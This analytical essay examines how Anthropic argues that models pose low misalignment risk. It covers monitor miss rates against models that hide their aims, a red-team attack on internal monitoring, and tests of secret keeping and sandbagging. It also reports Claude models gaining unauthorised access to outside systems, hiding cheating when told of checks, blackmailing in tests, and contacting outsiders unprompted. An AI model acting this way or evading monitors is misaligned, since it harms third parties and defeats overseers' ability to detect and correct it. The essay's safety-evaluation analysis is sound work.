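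Even 300 independent tests support the 1 percent figure only if the systems in deployment resemble the ones tested. A system that hides its aims breaks this assumption, because most test models don't hide theirs. Suppose the log misses 1 percent of dangerous systems that resemble the test models and 80 percent of those that hide. If one dangerous system in ten hides, the log will miss 8.9 percent overall. Running 3,000 tests without a miss might show that the first rate is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, but the overall miss rate would still be 8.1 percent. Researchers would need to test systems that hide their aims, and they can only build the kinds of hiding they have thought of.

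Anthropic's April update contains an example of this, though from a monitor that reads transcripts and not activations. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring. The monitor caught attacks in 14 of 15 categories that a model had generated, but almost none that used the best human strategy. The average catch rate across all these attacks would therefore be a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch a system that knew the best strategy and used it every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview couldn't reliably exploit such weaknesses, in which case the company's safety depends partly on what the model doesn't know.

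A search can also miss an incident that no one is hiding. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search had overlooked some transcripts that belonged in that group, and one contained a fourth incident.

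Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Its size is more reassuring than the test of its accuracy. The known incidents work a little like planted flaws, because they show that the search could find something. But finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

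### Keeping the log out of training

Training a model against a monitored signal can make the signal less accurate without removing the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Models can also respond to what they are told about monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an experimental Claude model that often tried to hide its cheating when told somebody would check for it.

The obvious remedy is to keep the log out of training. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its alignment audits or the monitors it uses during training and deployment. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a small, static test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, so the audits and monitors can still provide fairly independent evidence of whether the fix worked.

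This means the developer has to give up the quickest response to a log that shows a bad aim, which is to penalise the model until the entry disappears. Anthropic spent several months developing a remedy for Claude's tendency to blackmail people in certain tests. It has deliberately left some other problems alone, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough. A smaller company might find it hard to be so patient when a competitor is about to release a product.

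Researchers would like to know how well a model could hide information if it were trained to, but training it against a monitor that reads its reasoning could make it better at hiding than it would otherwise have become. Anthropic decided against this training for Mythos Preview, so its tests may understate how well the model could hide information.

Mistakes can also expose the log to training. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in computer use, office tasks and some science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, though it says the error may have affected their ability to keep secrets. A developer could make the same mistake with a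 thought log, even though it contains readings of activations instead of written reasoning.

Some pressure to hide would remain even if nobody made a mistake. Mythos Preview was trained early on partly from the reasoning of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had been encouraged to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Developers also act on what monitors find. After seeing worrying behaviour in early internal use, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised it. The company did not reward the model for completing the task in these exercises, because that might have encouraged it to do the same things less visibly. Mowshowitz argues that any use of monitoring results beyond a last-resort alarm will favour models that are harder to monitor. That seems right as a tendency, though acting on a few findings a year would probably exert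 little pressure.

### How Anthropic argues from what it hasn't found

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. Much of Anthropic's case concerned whether the model could hide things, which people can assess without knowing what the model thinks.

One part of the case is about opaque reasoning, which a model does without writing it legibly. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully reports how it reasons, and claims only that if Mythos Preview doesn't mention something in its written reasoning, any benefit it gets from writing probably doesn't come from thinking about that thing step by step. Like Korbak's argument, this claim relies on the limit to how much a model can work out in a single pass through its layers.

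Two results support this argument. Written reasoning let Mythos Preview solve much longer maths problems than it could without it. When researchers replaced its reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so the useful information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code. But Anthropic admits that some harmful behaviour, such as secretly doing worse work than it could, may not need long reasoning. The argument has also weakened quickly, because Mythos 5.2 can do so much without writing.

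The other part is secret keeping, or whether a model can act on something without mentioning it. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a hidden side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. In another test, an investigator tried to get a model to reveal a password over a long conversation, and none of the recent Claude models could reliably keep it secret. Anthropic notes that the password may be harder to keep secret than an aim acquired in training, because the model reads the password in its instructions.

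A model with something to hide might fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it would expect to see reasoning about such a plan in the transcripts. That is rather circular, since the tests are meant to measure whether a model can keep a plan out of its transcripts. Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview's scores on the side-task tests were a plausible continuation of earlier models' scores, and a model faking its results would have had to know what scores that trend predicted.

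Anthropic used internal readings as supporting evidence. It said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models. To address the worry that Mythos Preview recognised tests, it relied mainly on the model's behaviour in real work inside the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a more formal argument. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, and its first claim is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains that many of the later claims depend on this one, because in them Anthropic infers that some kind of misalignment is probably rare or absent from not having seen signs of it. That inference works only if a misaligned model would have shown signs. According to Mowshowitz, the report itself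 acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the first one were false.

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now. But he objects that most of the evidence comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding might also be good at recognising tests. He says the evidence from NLAs provides "some reassurance". So readings of activations were useful to the August argument, but only on the assumption that the NLAs would have detected a model's suspicion that it was being tested, even if the model was trying to hide it.

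A later claim in the argument is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain hidden problems. The forum post breaks this claim into four steps: the model would try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where somebody was monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then fix the problem. The uncertainty compounds with each step. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 81 percent.

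Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It based the change on what models had done to real computer systems.

The incidents also raise a difficulty unrelated to hiding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two flaws in the models, including motivated reasoning. Through motivated reasoning, a model may come to sincerely believe something convenient, such as that a system it is attacking isn't real. An accurate log would record that belief and contain no intention to do wrong. Investigators would need to find out how the model had formed the belief, and a log that recorded reasons as well as attitudes would help them more.

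### What an outside reviewer can check

Outsiders can check the reasoning in an argument like Anthropic's even when they can't check the readings behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

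A review on these terms can find a weak inference or an overconfident estimate, but it can't establish whether a particular blank reading was correct, which would require transcripts, activations and probably new experiments. METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring were a more direct test, but they too tested what the monitor could catch rather than what the models believed. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has announced a new policy that gives evaluators more access.

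### What would survive if the log were compromised

A developer could prepare for evasion by assuming that any blank in the log might be false, then checking which conclusions still hold.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | If blanks can't be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to do a certain task | It has done the task | Stands |
| An agent tried to get round a restriction | Its actions and the record of the block | Stands |
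| The model needs to write in order to make complex plans | Scores with and without written reasoning | Stands, unless the model did badly on purpose |
| The model behaved well without suspecting a test | Low readings of evaluation awareness | Falls |
| The model has no widespread hidden aim | No warning signs in audits, monitoring or readings | Much weaker |

Anthropic's April argument would mostly hold if the readings of activations alone were compromised, because they were mainly extra support. It would be much weaker if written reasoning were compromised too, since the tests of secret keeping and much of the monitoring depend on it. That possibility is becoming harder to dismiss, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

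In August, Anthropic also claimed that it was somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even from widespread misalignment it didn't know about. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that got past every check would probably also get past whatever was supposed to contain it. His objection is strongest for safeguards that act only after someone detects a problem. A safeguard that limits what every model can do, such as withholding the password to a bank account, works whether or not anyone has noticed the misalignment.

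Such limits also need checking. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet the whole time.
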